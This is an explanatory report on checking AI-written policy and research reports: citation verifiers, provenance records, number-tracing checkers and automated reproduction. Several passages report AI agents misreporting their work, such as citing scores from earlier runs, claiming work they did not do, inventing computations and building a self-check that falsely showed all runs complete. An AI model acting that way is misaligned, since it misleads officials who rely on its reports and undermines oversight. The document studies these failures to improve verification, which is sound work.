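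- Sufficiency: is the source strong enough for the claim? This probe looks at the burden of proof and at local findings inflated into broad ones. The ministry's "raised" fails, because a comparison of firms that chose to apply with firms that did not is weak evidence of cause.

Each probe returns a structured verdict with a written explanation of how the source meets or misses the rubric. Robert Buccigrossi, chief technology officer of the federal contractor TCG, adds in *A New NIST ITL Project Can Help Build Trust in Federal AI* that the probes give scores from 0 to 1. The pipeline stores the verdicts beside the report as an audit trail that other programs can read. An official could then list all citations with low sufficiency scores and read only those.

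NIST's "completeness" covers only the sources that a report cites. An earlier framework that Mayfield (2024) helped develop tests for missing content using a list of facts that a good report must contain, written as questions and answers.

A single fault can fall under more than one of the three probes, although the record of the code describes them as mutually exclusive. Changing "employed more" to "raised", for example, makes the claim more certain, which is a matter of completeness. The study design also doesn't support the stronger claim, which is a matter of sufficiency, and a strict reader could add that the evaluators never stated it.

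NIST has published the code, the rubrics and an extract from an example report that the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote from a computer science textbook. Neither the project page nor the code record gives a figure for how often the probes' verdicts match people's. The slides list testing whether probes improve accuracy as future work, and NIST announced the webinar as a presentation of "early research". The design is sensible and easy to inspect, but it is not yet known whether it works. Results from tests on a fixed library would also only partly apply to an agent that searches the open web.

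### How well verifiers match human judgment

Mocan and colleagues tested RefVerifier on 145 confirmed pairs of citing passages and references from eight scientific manuscripts. One person labelled each pair without seeing the tool's verdict, which matched the person's label 71 percent of the time. In most of the mismatches, the person's label was "Supported" and the tool's verdict was "Partially Supported".

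The annotator appears to have marked 118 of the 145 pairs as supported, so a program that always answered "Supported" would have agreed with the annotator in 81 percent of cases, compared with RefVerifier's 71 percent, without catching any bad citations. The sample contains so few bad citations that the test provides little evidence about whether RefVerifier finds them.

The tool's clearer advantage is speed. The median run took 11 minutes, and the median manuscript had about 60 claims. Downloading the sources usually took most of the run. At 12 minutes per claim, as in the earlier example, a person would need 12 hours to check 60 claims, which would cost $780.

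Goo and colleagues asked how much the result of such a check depends on the verifier. They had four open models answer research questions, with and without two published research agents, and had five verifiers check the same answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 percent, depending mainly on the verifier.

They also tested the verifiers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled. Here are the results in terms of errors caught and false alarms:

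| Verifier | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 54% | 10% |
| The judge built into the OpenScholar agent | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

In the earlier example of 200 claims with 10 errors, AttrScore-3B would catch about five errors and raise 19 false alarms. Reviewing its flags at 12 minutes each would cost about $320. GPT-4o would catch about nine errors and raise 103 false alarms, and reviewing its flags would cost about $1,450. Catching each additional error would cost roughly $300.

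These rates will not carry over exactly to other texts. If a verifier had wrongly flagged 75 percent of the sound citations in the agents' answers, it would have flagged far more than 18 percent of the citations there, so the labelled pairs were evidently harder to judge. GPT-4o is also an old model. But the strict verifiers were no better than the lenient one at telling sound citations from unsound ones. When Goo and colleagues adjusted three of the verifiers to catch the same share of errors, the three raised similar numbers of false alarms. Much of the difference in the table therefore comes from how readily each verifier flags a citation.

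On 300 cited sentences from the agents' answers, the same three verifiers agreed closely about which citations were supported, with agreement of 0.90 to 0.96. On which to flag, their agreement was only 0.27 to 0.30. The usual formula for this measure is

agreement on flags = 2 × (citations both verifiers flag) / (flags from one + flags from the other)

Suppose two verifiers each flag 20 of the 300 sentences, and only six sentences appear on both lists. Their agreement on flags is 12/40, or 0.30. Their agreement on supported citations is 0.95, which is high partly because most citations are sound. An official with only one list would investigate 14 sentences that the other verifier did not flag and miss 14 that it flagged.

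Goo and colleagues do not try to pick the right list. Instead, they set the flagging threshold to guarantee a minimum recall, using citations that people have already labelled unsupported. The verifier gives each of these *n* citations a score, where a low score means weak support. Sorted from lowest to highest, the score in position

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

becomes the threshold, where *α* is the share of unsupported citations that the user is willing to miss. With 99 labelled citations and a tolerance of 10 percent, *k* is 90, and the program flags everything that scores no higher than the 90th citation. If a new unsupported citation resembles the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being at or below the threshold.

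The guarantee depends on that resemblance. The team's labelled examples paired claims with irrelevant passages from the same paper, which are easy to reject. A threshold set to catch 90 percent of these mismatched pairs caught only 37 percent of unsupported claims in a harder set, where the passage was on topic but did not back the claim. A threshold set to catch 98 percent caught 61 percent. Most bad citations in a policy report are probably of the harder kind, so a ministry would need labelled examples from its own reports. With those, it could restore the guarantee, but it would have more flags to review.

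A test with law-trained annotators gave more encouraging results. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent drafts a legal answer and another checks each claim against the sources, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Two annotators labelled 148 claims as supported, partial, unsupported or miscited, without seeing the checker's labels. They agreed on 88.5 percent of the claims, and the researchers scored the checker on those 131. Of the claims it flagged as weakly supported, 80 percent were also weak by the annotators' labels, and it caught 88 percent of the claims they judged weak. But it chose the same exact label as the annotators only 45.8 percent of the time. Of the 35 claims it labelled miscited, they gave that label to 15.

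The recall figure is probably somewhat too high. The sample contained equal numbers of each of the tool's four labels, so the tool had flagged three-quarters of the claims. In normal use it probably passes a larger share, and any errors among the passed claims would lower the recall. The annotators were collaborators on the project, and they saw only the claims that the tool had split out, so they could not notice any it had dropped. Still, the result supports using the tool to find claims that need checking and having a person decide what is wrong with them.

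Qian and colleagues also found that a tool that is useful for detecting unsupported claims can do harm when it decides which answers must be rewritten. In one version of the system, an answer had to be rewritten unless the tool verified at least 95 percent of its claims. This rule triggered rewrites of almost every answer, and the share of correct answers with traceable citations fell from 70.8 to 48.1 percent. NIST plans to let its research agent correct the problems that its probes find, and should test whether those corrections also make answers worse.

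All of these tools still have difficulty checking claims that something is absent. In one of GANDR's published examples, a draft stated that a contract does not address ownership of intellectual property and cited a clause about revenue sharing. The tool reasonably flagged the claim, but no single clause could have supported it. "No evaluation has found that firms replaced older workers" is also a claim about absence, and checking it requires a new search.

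None of these tests shows whether a supported claim is true, because a report can accurately quote a bad study. When Goo and colleagues used their verifier to judge whether medical studies had reached a positive or negative conclusion, it did hardly better than chance. They had expected this, because they built it to compare a claim with a passage.

Even people who compare whole reports may pay little attention to citations. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, had people choose the better of two AI-written research reports in 80 pairs, and built an automated judge that checks sources only for claims that could affect its decision. The judge matched people's overall preference in 69 pairs, with or without the results of those checks. The checks may have added little. It's also possible that people comparing two long reports rarely open the footnotes, which would make their preferences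 a poor standard for testing source checks. The judge matched people less often on the quality of evidence (58.75 percent) than on any of the other four qualities, such as reasoning and readability.

### When several sources support one claim

Sometimes several sources together support a whole claim that none of them covers alone. *Dr.Credit* gives the example "A launched in 2024 and raised $10 million", where one source confirms the launch and another confirms the funding. Its verifier checks the claim against the sources together, which is reasonable when the claim only joins two separate facts.

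Causal claims need more care, because a verifier that checks each element of a claim separately could approve a causal link that no source supports. Suppose a report says that the subsidy raised youth employment by 4 percent. One source confirms that the subsidy began in 2023, and another confirms that youth employment rose by 4 percent that year, but neither shows that the subsidy caused the rise.

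A fact should be more credible when several sources confirm it. *DUET* (2026) instructs its agents to call a figure corroborated only if they retrieved more than one page that shows it, and to name each page. This stops an agent from claiming a consensus it never saw, but the pages may have copied the same press release. Mocan and colleagues cite a case from medicine in which an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage spread through a network of 242 papers and gained authority through repeated citation.

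AutoVerifier, the system that Du and colleagues built to assess claims about new technology, tries to measure whether sources are independent. It looks for shared authors, shared institutions and close links in the citation network, then rates each source's independence as high, medium or low. Sources with low ratings count for less when the system assesses how much the literature agrees.

The team tested AutoVerifier on a single case, the quantum computing paper mentioned above, which claimed that its algorithm ran faster than conventional methods. AutoVerifier gathered 11 sources. Four were supporting papers led by the same company, Kipu Quantum, which sells the algorithm, and each shared at least four of the original paper's six authors. The two outside evaluations that directly tested the algorithm both contradicted the claim. One of them came from a competitor, D-Wave, and AutoVerifier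 rated its independence as medium. A reader who only counted papers would have found some support for the claim, but none of it was independent.

This demonstration is persuasive, but it does not measure the system's accuracy. Du and colleagues had no quantum expertise and did not compare the system's findings with known answers. They also chose a claim that already had published rebuttals, so there was contrary evidence to find, whereas few evaluations of job subsidies attract such rebuttals.

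The test also misses dependence that comes from shared data, which is important for government evidence. Two university teams with no authors or institutions in common may both analyse the labour ministry's payroll file. If the file counts job changers as new hires, both teams will find the same false effect, and judged by AutoVerifier's three signals, they would appear to have confirmed each other. A better test would also record which dataset each study used. This is often easy to find in the methods section and may matter more than connections between the researchers.

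### Partial support and overstatement

"Partly supported" is the most important verdict for policy reports, because outright contradiction is easy to recognise and authors have little reason to cite a source that refutes them. But current tools handle this verdict worst. Reviewers who tried RefVerifier complained that it gave this verdict over small differences in terminology, and one would have upgraded about a third of these verdicts to "Supported".

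The way researchers count partial support can greatly change their results. On one set of biomedical citations, RefVerifier's accuracy was 72 percent when Mocan and colleagues treated "Partially Supported" as support and 32 percent when they treated it as insufficient information. A vendor could honestly report either figure. Part of the problem is that the test's labels put direct contradictions in the same category as oversimplifications.

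Some overstatements cannot be detected from the passage a verifier reads. For example, the evaluators' warning about which firms applied may appear 20 pages after the 4 percent figure. A search for passages that resemble the claim is likely to miss the warning, which may mention neither youth employment nor 4 percent. *The Warrant Gap* has a separate label, "undercutter", for evidence that supports a claim locally but fails because of missing conditions or omitted context. However, its system does not solve this problem.

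Vague categories are only part of the problem. GANDR's two annotators agreed on 88.5 percent of their labels, so trained people can apply such distinctions consistently, at least in law and within a single project. Nobody has yet shown the same for policy evidence. A useful study would have several specialists examine real citations from government reports and judge the population, date, size and causal strength of each claim separately. It would show which of these judgments people can agree on, and only those are worth automating.

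A verifier could also propose the smallest change that would make the sentence accurate: "In 2021 and 2022, firms that received the subsidy employed 4 percent more workers aged 18 to 29 than similar firms that did not." An official can compare the two versions in seconds and see how they differ, without interpreting a label. Researchers could test such corrections by asking each cited study's authors whether they accept them.

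How much the difference matters still depends on the decision. If the ministry wants to restrict the subsidy to people under 25, the mismatch in ages could be decisive. If it is deciding whether to keep the scheme, the word "raised" matters far more. A verifier that is given only a sentence and its source cannot determine which decision the sentence will inform.

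## Tracing reported numbers to the data and runs behind them

Some of the most important numbers in a government report have no published source because the agent computed them itself. One example is the labour ministry's 4 percent, which came from the agent's seventh run instead of its last. To catch this error, a checker has to find out which run produced the number and whether the report describes that run.

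### Checks that need only the text

Two older tools, statcheck and GRIM, look for numbers in a document that cannot be right given the other numbers around them.

Statcheck recomputes p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. If a report gives a z-statistic of 1.80 and a p-value of 0.04 for a two-sided test, one of the two is wrong, because the p-value for that z-statistic is 0.07. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers ran statcheck on roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

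GRIM tests whether a reported mean is possible given the number of answers behind it. Suppose 25 people rate a service with whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the report gives a mean of 3.47. The ratings add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by 25. The closest possible means are 86/25, or 3.44, and 87/25, or 3.48, so 3.47 is impossible. The test is weaker for larger groups. With 25 answers, only 25 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible, so GRIM would detect about three-quarters of random misprints. With 100 answers or more, every two-decimal value is possible, so the test can't detect errors in a payroll file with thousands of workers.

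Both tools cost almost nothing to run and need no access to the data, but they only check whether a document is consistent with itself. The ministry's 4 percent would pass, because its p-value came from the same wrong run and agrees with it. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent-written paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 1. The agent had replaced the benchmark's measure with its own and used it to score both its method and the baseline, so the paper was internally consistent.

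### What a provenance record contains

Provenance is the recorded path from a reported number back to the data, code and run that produced it. For the ministry's number, a minimal record could look like this:

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "raised youth employment by 4 percent", in the summary |
| Output line | `effect_percent: 4.02`, in the results file of run 7 |
| Run | Run 7 of 12, with its start time and settings |
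| Code | The exact version of the program, identified by a hash |
| Data | The payroll file with duplicates still in it, identified by a hash |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. With this record, an official could see within minutes that the number was calculated before duplicates were removed. Otherwise, someone would have to search the folder or repeat the analysis.

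The record's value depends on who writes it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI agents, distinguishes links that the software running the agent logged automatically, links that a model or person inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared. Automatic logs are the safest for government evidence, because an agent that confuses run 7 with run 12 when it writes the summary can make the same mistake when it declares where the number came from.

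### Tags that tie a claim to its record

ScientistOne, a system from Google that carries out research and writes papers about it, attaches tags to its claims as it writes. Before drafting a paper, it produces an outline in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a particular item, such as a line in the experiment log, a score file or a citation. A program confirms that each item exists and that the main score matches the best run. After the system has drafted the paper, a verifier checks each claim according to its type:

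- For a number, it looks up the tagged log line and compares the values.
- For a citation, it looks in the bibliography, and a language model judges whether the abstract supports the claim.
- For a description of the method, it consults the experiment logs.

A conclusion should follow from claims that have already passed, but Meng and colleagues say that checking this remains an open problem.

In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims passed. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the program that extracts numbers. For example, it treated the memory size in "80GB GPU" as a result. At most four of the failures were real mismatches.

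This is a good result on a narrow test. A number passes if it is within 5 percent of the value on the line that the system itself tagged, so a reported 4.2 would pass if that line said 4.0. A secondary number from the wrong run would also pass if its tag pointed to that run's log. The system then removes the tags from the finished paper. A government buyer should not allow this, because the tags would let someone else repeat the check easily.

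The extra check on the main score addresses a problem found in another paper-writing agent, Sakana's AI Scientist-v2. Meng and colleagues could not confirm the scores it reported in 7 of 12 papers. In four of these, the agent had used a better score from a different stage of its experiments. One paper reported 25.39 for a solution that had scored 22.79.

### Checking official statistics as they are displayed

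Many numbers in government reports come from official databases, which makes them easier to check. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a way to do this at the moment a reader sees the number. Solatorio works in the World Bank's data group. The protocol has three steps:

1. The database returns each figure with an identifier, along with the indicator, country, year and unit.
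2. The language model writes its answer and puts the identifier in a tag around the number.
3. A separate program looks up the identifier, compares the two values and displays a "verified" mark if they match.

A number without a tag gets no mark, and a number that fails the comparison gets a warning. Only the separate program can add the mark, so the model cannot fake it by typing a tick.

In Solatorio's demonstration, the database listed the Philippines' 2024 economic growth as 5.69201612823412 percent. The model wrote 5.69, and the program displayed a warning because its rule required an exact match. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimals would have passed 5.69, but one that allowed rounding to a whole number would also have passed 6, which Solatorio elsewhere uses as an example of a wrong answer. Solatorio suggests that statistical agencies publish rounding rules with their data.

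The protocol guarantees that a marked number matches a database entry under the chosen rule, but it does not check the words around the number. If a model correctly tagged the Philippines' 5.7 percent but put it in a sentence about Indonesia, the number would still get its mark, although a reader who opened the details would see that it was for the Philippines. The protocol also does not yet cover ratios, totals or other numbers calculated from database entries. Solatorio reports no error rates, so how often models would tag numbers correctly is unknown.

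In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents attach a real number to the wrong thing. They asked three agents 540 questions about US company filings and checked each reported number for value, binding and support. "Value" means the digits and arithmetic match the source. "Binding" means the number refers to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the claim gives it. "Support" means an authoritative source backs both the value and the binding.

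One question was how many shares in Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. For each agent, between 67.5 and 81.8 percent of failing claims passed on value but failed on binding. Some of these claims were correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs rather than mislabelled numbers. Some errors also arose because the search did not retrieve the right filing.

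Official statistics can cause similar errors. In the filings that Zhu and colleagues used, amounts are in thousands of dollars before 3 January 2023 and in dollars from then on, so an agent that copies the digits correctly can still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### How agents report their own experiments

When an agent runs its own experiments, its numbers can't be checked against an official database. The only evidence is in the files it leaves behind, which may contain thousands of results. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how faithfully agents report such work. They gave nine agents 15 scientific papers, nearly all with authors from US national laboratories, and asked for a follow-up to each. An author of each original paper had chosen the research question and the conditions a good answer must meet. The instructions required every number to trace to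 an entry in the agents' logs.

GPT-6 Astra graded each of the 135 submissions four times against a checklist. Only 21 passed every integrity item. Of these, 11 came from GPT-6 Astra itself, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5, and none came from the other six agents. No submission met all the scientists' conditions.

A submission fails the integrity test if it fails any single item. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 89 percent of the individual items, but only 40 percent of its submissions passed. If passing 90 percent of the items were enough, 31 of its submissions would pass, but still none from the other six agents.

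The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 submissions, numbers that contradicted the records in 85, and claims of work that the agent had not done in 68. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a plan written before the experiments or a log for each run, were inadequate. So telling an agent to keep a provenance record does not ensure that it will keep an adequate one.

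An agent's own checks are not a reliable substitute either. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments, but the program it wrote to launch them left out four. The model then built a completeness check from the launch program's list instead of the original plan, and the check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete.

### Most unsupported numbers were real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked whether these failures were fabrications by looking for the numbers in the agents' files. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 traced to the result that the paper described, 47 appeared in the files only as the result of a different experiment, metric or run, and six appeared nowhere.

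The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. After adjusting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81 percent of unsupported numbers exist in the agent's files but belong to something else. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method, but that score belonged to the method it was meant to beat. Another presented the error from a single run as the average of three. A third reported a 1.57-fold increase in the size of a quantum circuit, but the 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken.

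Even the six missing numbers may not have been made up, since an agent could have calculated them without saving the result or taken them from earlier papers.

This finding covers only results, so it doesn't show that agents rarely make things up. The study labelled only numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, so it left out claims such as "we repeated the experiment ten times". One paper made that claim although the agent had run only nine repetitions. The 68 submissions in which the judge found false claims of completed work include errors of this kind.

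### Finding the right result among many matching numbers

Searching the agent's files for the reported number is the obvious automated check, but it accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples. Large folders of results contain so many values that almost any short number turns up somewhere. When the researchers slightly altered genuine numbers to make them wrong, 88 percent still matched something in the files.

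Their own checker also asks whether the words around a number in the paper match the words around it in the files. It takes the sentence, or the table's row label, column header and caption, and compares it with the file name and labels of each matching result. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because a number that an agent wrote in its notes is not evidence that an experiment produced it. The context score is

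score = shared words / (√(words in either) × √(words in the claim's context))

Suppose the claim's context has nine distinct words and the result's labels have ten, with three in common. Together they have 16 distinct words, so the score is 3 / (4 × 3), or 0.25. A number needs a score of at least 0.12 to be certified.

A wrong number could reach that score by luck if the files contain many similar results with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, each of which is the same claim with a slightly different number. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.4583 itself. The checker certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than all ten decoys.

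One paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749, which matched a result labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits`. The match scored 0.38 and beat every decoy, so the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11. The checker did not certify that match, and the human labellers also judged it to be the wrong source.

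The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable, a precision of 92 percent. Certifying all 211 numbers without checking them would have given 75 percent. The researchers fixed the main settings before they labelled anything. The checker was right about 27 of 29 on a fresh set of submissions.

The drawback is low coverage. The checker certified only 23 percent of the numbers in the fresh set, after adjustment for how the researchers had drawn the sample. Of the numbers it did not certify, 57 percent in the fresh set and 72 percent in the earlier set were sound. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to look further, not evidence of an error.

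The table shows what each part of the checker contributes and how the language model Claude Opus 5.5 did on the same job. The table counts every number without a certificate as flagged. The last column shows how often each method certified deliberately wrong decoys.

| Method | Recall | False alarm rate | Decoys certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere | 6% | 0% | 87% |
| Context score, without the decoy test | 85% | 40% | 19% |
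| Context score and decoy test | 87% | 51% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 5% | Not tested |

The context score accounts for nearly all the misplaced numbers caught. The decoy test catches few others and raises more false alarms, but it matters if an agent invents a number that resembles a real one.

Claude saw each claim with the three best matches that the checker had found. It recognised almost all the sound numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. The two methods are more useful together, as the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning show:

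| Certified by | Numbers | Traceable | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 52 | 51 | 1 |
| Claude only | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| The checker only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 22 | 3 | 19 |

An official with little time could accept the first group and begin checking with the last, where most numbers are wrong, before moving to the two in between. The counts are small, and both people who labelled the numbers were on the research team. They agreed on 94 percent of the 48 numbers they both labelled.

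The papers averaged about 147 numbers that the checker could test. At 12 minutes each, a person would need 29 hours to trace them all, which would cost about $1,900. If the checker certified 23 percent of them, or 34 numbers, tracing the rest would cost about $1,470, saving roughly $440 a paper. Two or three of the certified numbers would probably be wrong.

### Two judges, two pass rates

GPT-6 Astra, the official judge in *Into the Unknown*, also wrote the most successful submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same checklist. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two models disagreed on eight submissions, seven of which Claude passed and GPT-6 Astra failed.

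Both judges found the fewest faults in OpenAI's agents, then Anthropic's, then the open-weight models. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to tell whether this was favouritism or chance. Nobody resolved the disagreements by hand, so it isn't known which judge was more accurate. The finding that most submissions failed is fairly secure, but the exact figure of 21 out of 135 depends on the judge.

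A judge can also miss problems because it checks too few numbers. The official checklist has only two or three items per submission on whether numbers can be traced, and Claude Opus 5.5's submissions passed 86 percent of them. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker on 99 submissions, it certified only 14 percent of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 76 percent of GPT-6 Astra's. Nearly all of Opus 5.5's numbers appeared somewhere in its files. The researchers suspect that it reports its headline numbers correctly and the others less carefully, but would need more labelled examples to confirm this. If they are right, an official who spot-checks only the summary will get too favourable an impression.

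### Computations that never ran

An agent can also describe a calculation it never carried out. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. In the main test, each model had to write a program, and the researchers graded the number the program returned rather than the number in the model's text.

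They confirmed ten responses that invented a computation. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a pair of older specialist models, and two from the small model Qwen-3.6-27B. They found none from frontier models, but searched only for suspicious wording, so they could have missed some. The problems were also short. In the long projects of *Into the Unknown*, the judge found false claims of completed work in 11 of Claude Opus 5's 15 submissions, but in only one of GPT-6 Astra's.

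Automatic logs expose an invented computation because they contain no matching run. They are less help when an agent performs a real calculation but misdescribes it. One of Ran and colleagues' problems, about how pollution spreads from a source, required Turner's coefficients. GPT-5.5 stated that it had used them, but its program used a different set. The resulting number traces to a real run, so only someone who reads the code would notice the mismatch.

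ScientistOne's verifier missed a similar error in one of its 15 papers. The paper described a search guided by a language model, but the program was a fixed routing method that used no language model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports an incident in which Claude Fable 5 combined accurate tables with invented explanations. This is one case, but it shows why readers should not trust a sentence just because a number in it has a mark next to it.

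### Certifying more numbers without certifying wrong ones

The main open problem is how to certify more sound numbers while keeping the certificates trustworthy. Loosening the settings of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker raised the share of sound numbers it certified from 34 to 55 percent, but it also raised the share of deliberately wrong numbers it certified from 1.3 to 8.7 percent.

The researchers looked at 37 sound numbers that the checker failed to certify. In 13 cases, the checker found the right result but scored it slightly too low, usually because the sentence contained several numbers. In 6, neighbouring results had such similar labels that a decoy scored equally well. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher, often one with a vague label. Many of these failures come from how agents label their results, so improving the records may help more than improving the matching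 method. A label such as `employment_effect_under25_final_run` is much easier to match than `result_3`.

Better still, a program could insert each number into the report directly from the results file and keep a permanent tag on it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect this to remove most of the misplaced numbers they found. An agent could still point the program at run 7, so the record also has to state which run is final and why.

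Rounded numbers and numbers that an agent calculates while writing need particular attention in government reports. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker ignores numbers with a single significant digit because they match too many things, so it would not test the ministry's "4 percent". Zhu and colleagues check calculated numbers, such as the difference between two regions, by repeating the formula on the logged inputs. A tag could store the formula in the same way.

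A useful experiment would start with finished government analyses that have complete logs. Researchers would replace some of the reported numbers with numbers from a different run, year or age group, then measure how many of the correct numbers and how many of the swapped ones each checker certifies. These swaps would be more like agents' real mistakes than decoys that differ only in the last digits. The experiment should also compare ordinary logs with tagged ones to show how much of the improvement comes from better records.

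Even complete coverage would not guarantee that the reported numbers are right. Suppose the ministry replaces 4 percent with the 2.5 percent from the last run and links it correctly to that run, the current code and the cleaned payroll file. The new number would still be wrong if the program counts workers who change firms as new hires.

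## Re-running the analysis

A provenance record identifies the program and data behind a number. Someone has to rerun the program to check whether it produces that number from that data. Checking whether the program is right usually requires reading it closely or writing another one.

### Reproduction, re-implementation and replication

Reproduction means getting the reported result again from the same data and code. Re-implementation uses the same data with newly written code, and replication tests the same finding on new data. Researchers often mix up these words, and many papers with "replication" in the title are about reproduction. Each check can reveal different errors in the labour ministry's report:

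| Check | What the checker does | An error it can reveal | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Runs the agent's program on the same payroll file | The 4 percent came from an earlier run | The program counts job changers as new hires |
| Re-implementation | Writes a new program from the report's description of the method | The program counts job changers as new hires | The payroll file contains wrong ages |
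| Replication | Tests the subsidy on another region's records | The effect appeared only in one region in a boom year | In both regions, firms that were already growing applied for the subsidy |

A mismatch also means something different in each case. If the ministry re-runs the agent's program and gets 2.5 percent instead of 4, the report doesn't match its own files and somebody has to correct it. If a newly written program gives 2.5, either program could be wrong, or the report may describe the method too vaguely to follow. If another region's records give 2.5, the original estimate may still be right for its own region.

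Trying other defensible methods on the same data is a separate exercise, because it tests the conclusion more than the calculation.

### Rebuilding and running the code

Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, describe an automated system for reproducing political science papers. The language model Claude decides which step comes next and interprets error messages, but fixed programs do all the calculations, so the model cannot invent a result. The system works in five steps:

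1. Collect: find the link to the authors' data and code in the paper and download the files.
2. Rebuild: recreate the software environment that the code needs.
3. Run: execute all the code and record every regression coefficient it produces. (A coefficient estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor.)
4. Match: read the coefficients in the paper's tables and compare them with the recorded ones.
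5. Diagnose: look for the cause of any mismatch, attempt up to three rounds of repairs and give a verdict.

One of the papers studied whether the size of polling stations affects vote buying in Colombia. The system ran the paper's 25 scripts and matched 31 of the 35 coefficients in the main tables. The other four depended on a survey file missing from the paper's package. The process took less than four minutes, including some extra statistical tests.

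Rebuilding the environment is difficult because code depends on things its author may never have written down. A script may look for its data in a folder that exists only on the author's laptop. It may call an add-on that the author installed years ago, or use a command that a later version of the software no longer accepts. Xu and Yang's system repaired faults like these in ten papers. Each repair should be logged, because a system that is allowed to edit code until the numbers match could also change the analysis.

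Authors can prevent most of these faults. They can record the exact version of every piece of software they used, which programmers call pinning. They can also put the code in a container, a package that includes the pinned software and most of the operating system, so it runs in nearly the same way on another computer.

*The Shifting Production Function*, by Brodeur and Barbarioli, recommends both measures and points out a newer problem. If an analysis uses a commercial language model, for example to sort survey answers into categories, the provider may change or withdraw the model without notice. A container cannot preserve a model that runs on the provider's computers, so the ministry should keep the model's raw outputs. A checker can then at least re-run every later step.

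Random numbers are another source of differences. The bootstrap, for example, estimates a result's margin of error by recalculating the result on many random samples drawn from the data. Unless the code sets a seed, which is a starting value that makes the computer draw the same random numbers each time, the margin of error differs slightly from run to run. This is one reason Xu and Yang compare only the estimates and not their margins of error. A checker should also try a few other seeds, because a conclusion that holds for only one seed is fragile.

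The checker also has to decide how closely the numbers must match. Xu and Yang round the program's output to the number of decimals printed in the paper and then require an exact match. An output of 4.0213 would match a printed 4.02, but 4.0261 would not. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a paper that reported 3.848456 as 3.9, apparently by rounding it to 3.85 first. Rounding once gives 3.8, so the paper would fail this test even though the error is harmless. A useful tool would report the size of each mismatch so that a person can quickly dismiss cases like this.

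### How often published analyses run again

Xu and Yang tried to reproduce 384 papers published between 2010 and 2025 in three leading political science journals. For 109 papers they found no data and code, and for another 24 the data were restricted. Of the remaining 251, the system fully reproduced 237 (94 percent, or 62 percent of the whole sample), meaning it matched every coefficient in the main regression tables. Missing material prevented far more reproductions than bad code did.

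The journals' transparency rules seem to have made a large difference. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, Xu and Yang estimate that the share of fully reproducible papers rose from 30 percent before the rules to 80 percent afterwards. The journal that was the first to pay an outside institute to run authors' code before publication had the highest rate. For papers with usable files, the median run took less than ten minutes. Xu and Yang give no cost in dollars.

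They also applied the system to 92 studies that used instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects without a randomised experiment. It completed 80 of them (87 percent) from download to final result. The files for the other 12 were no longer online, and when the researchers supplied saved copies, the system completed all 92. These completion rates are close to a best case, because the researchers had developed many of the repair rules on the same studies and checked at most three results in each.

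Matching could also make the results look slightly better than they are. The system compares the printed coefficients with everything the code produced, so some may match one from an unrelated regression by chance, as happened in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' searches.

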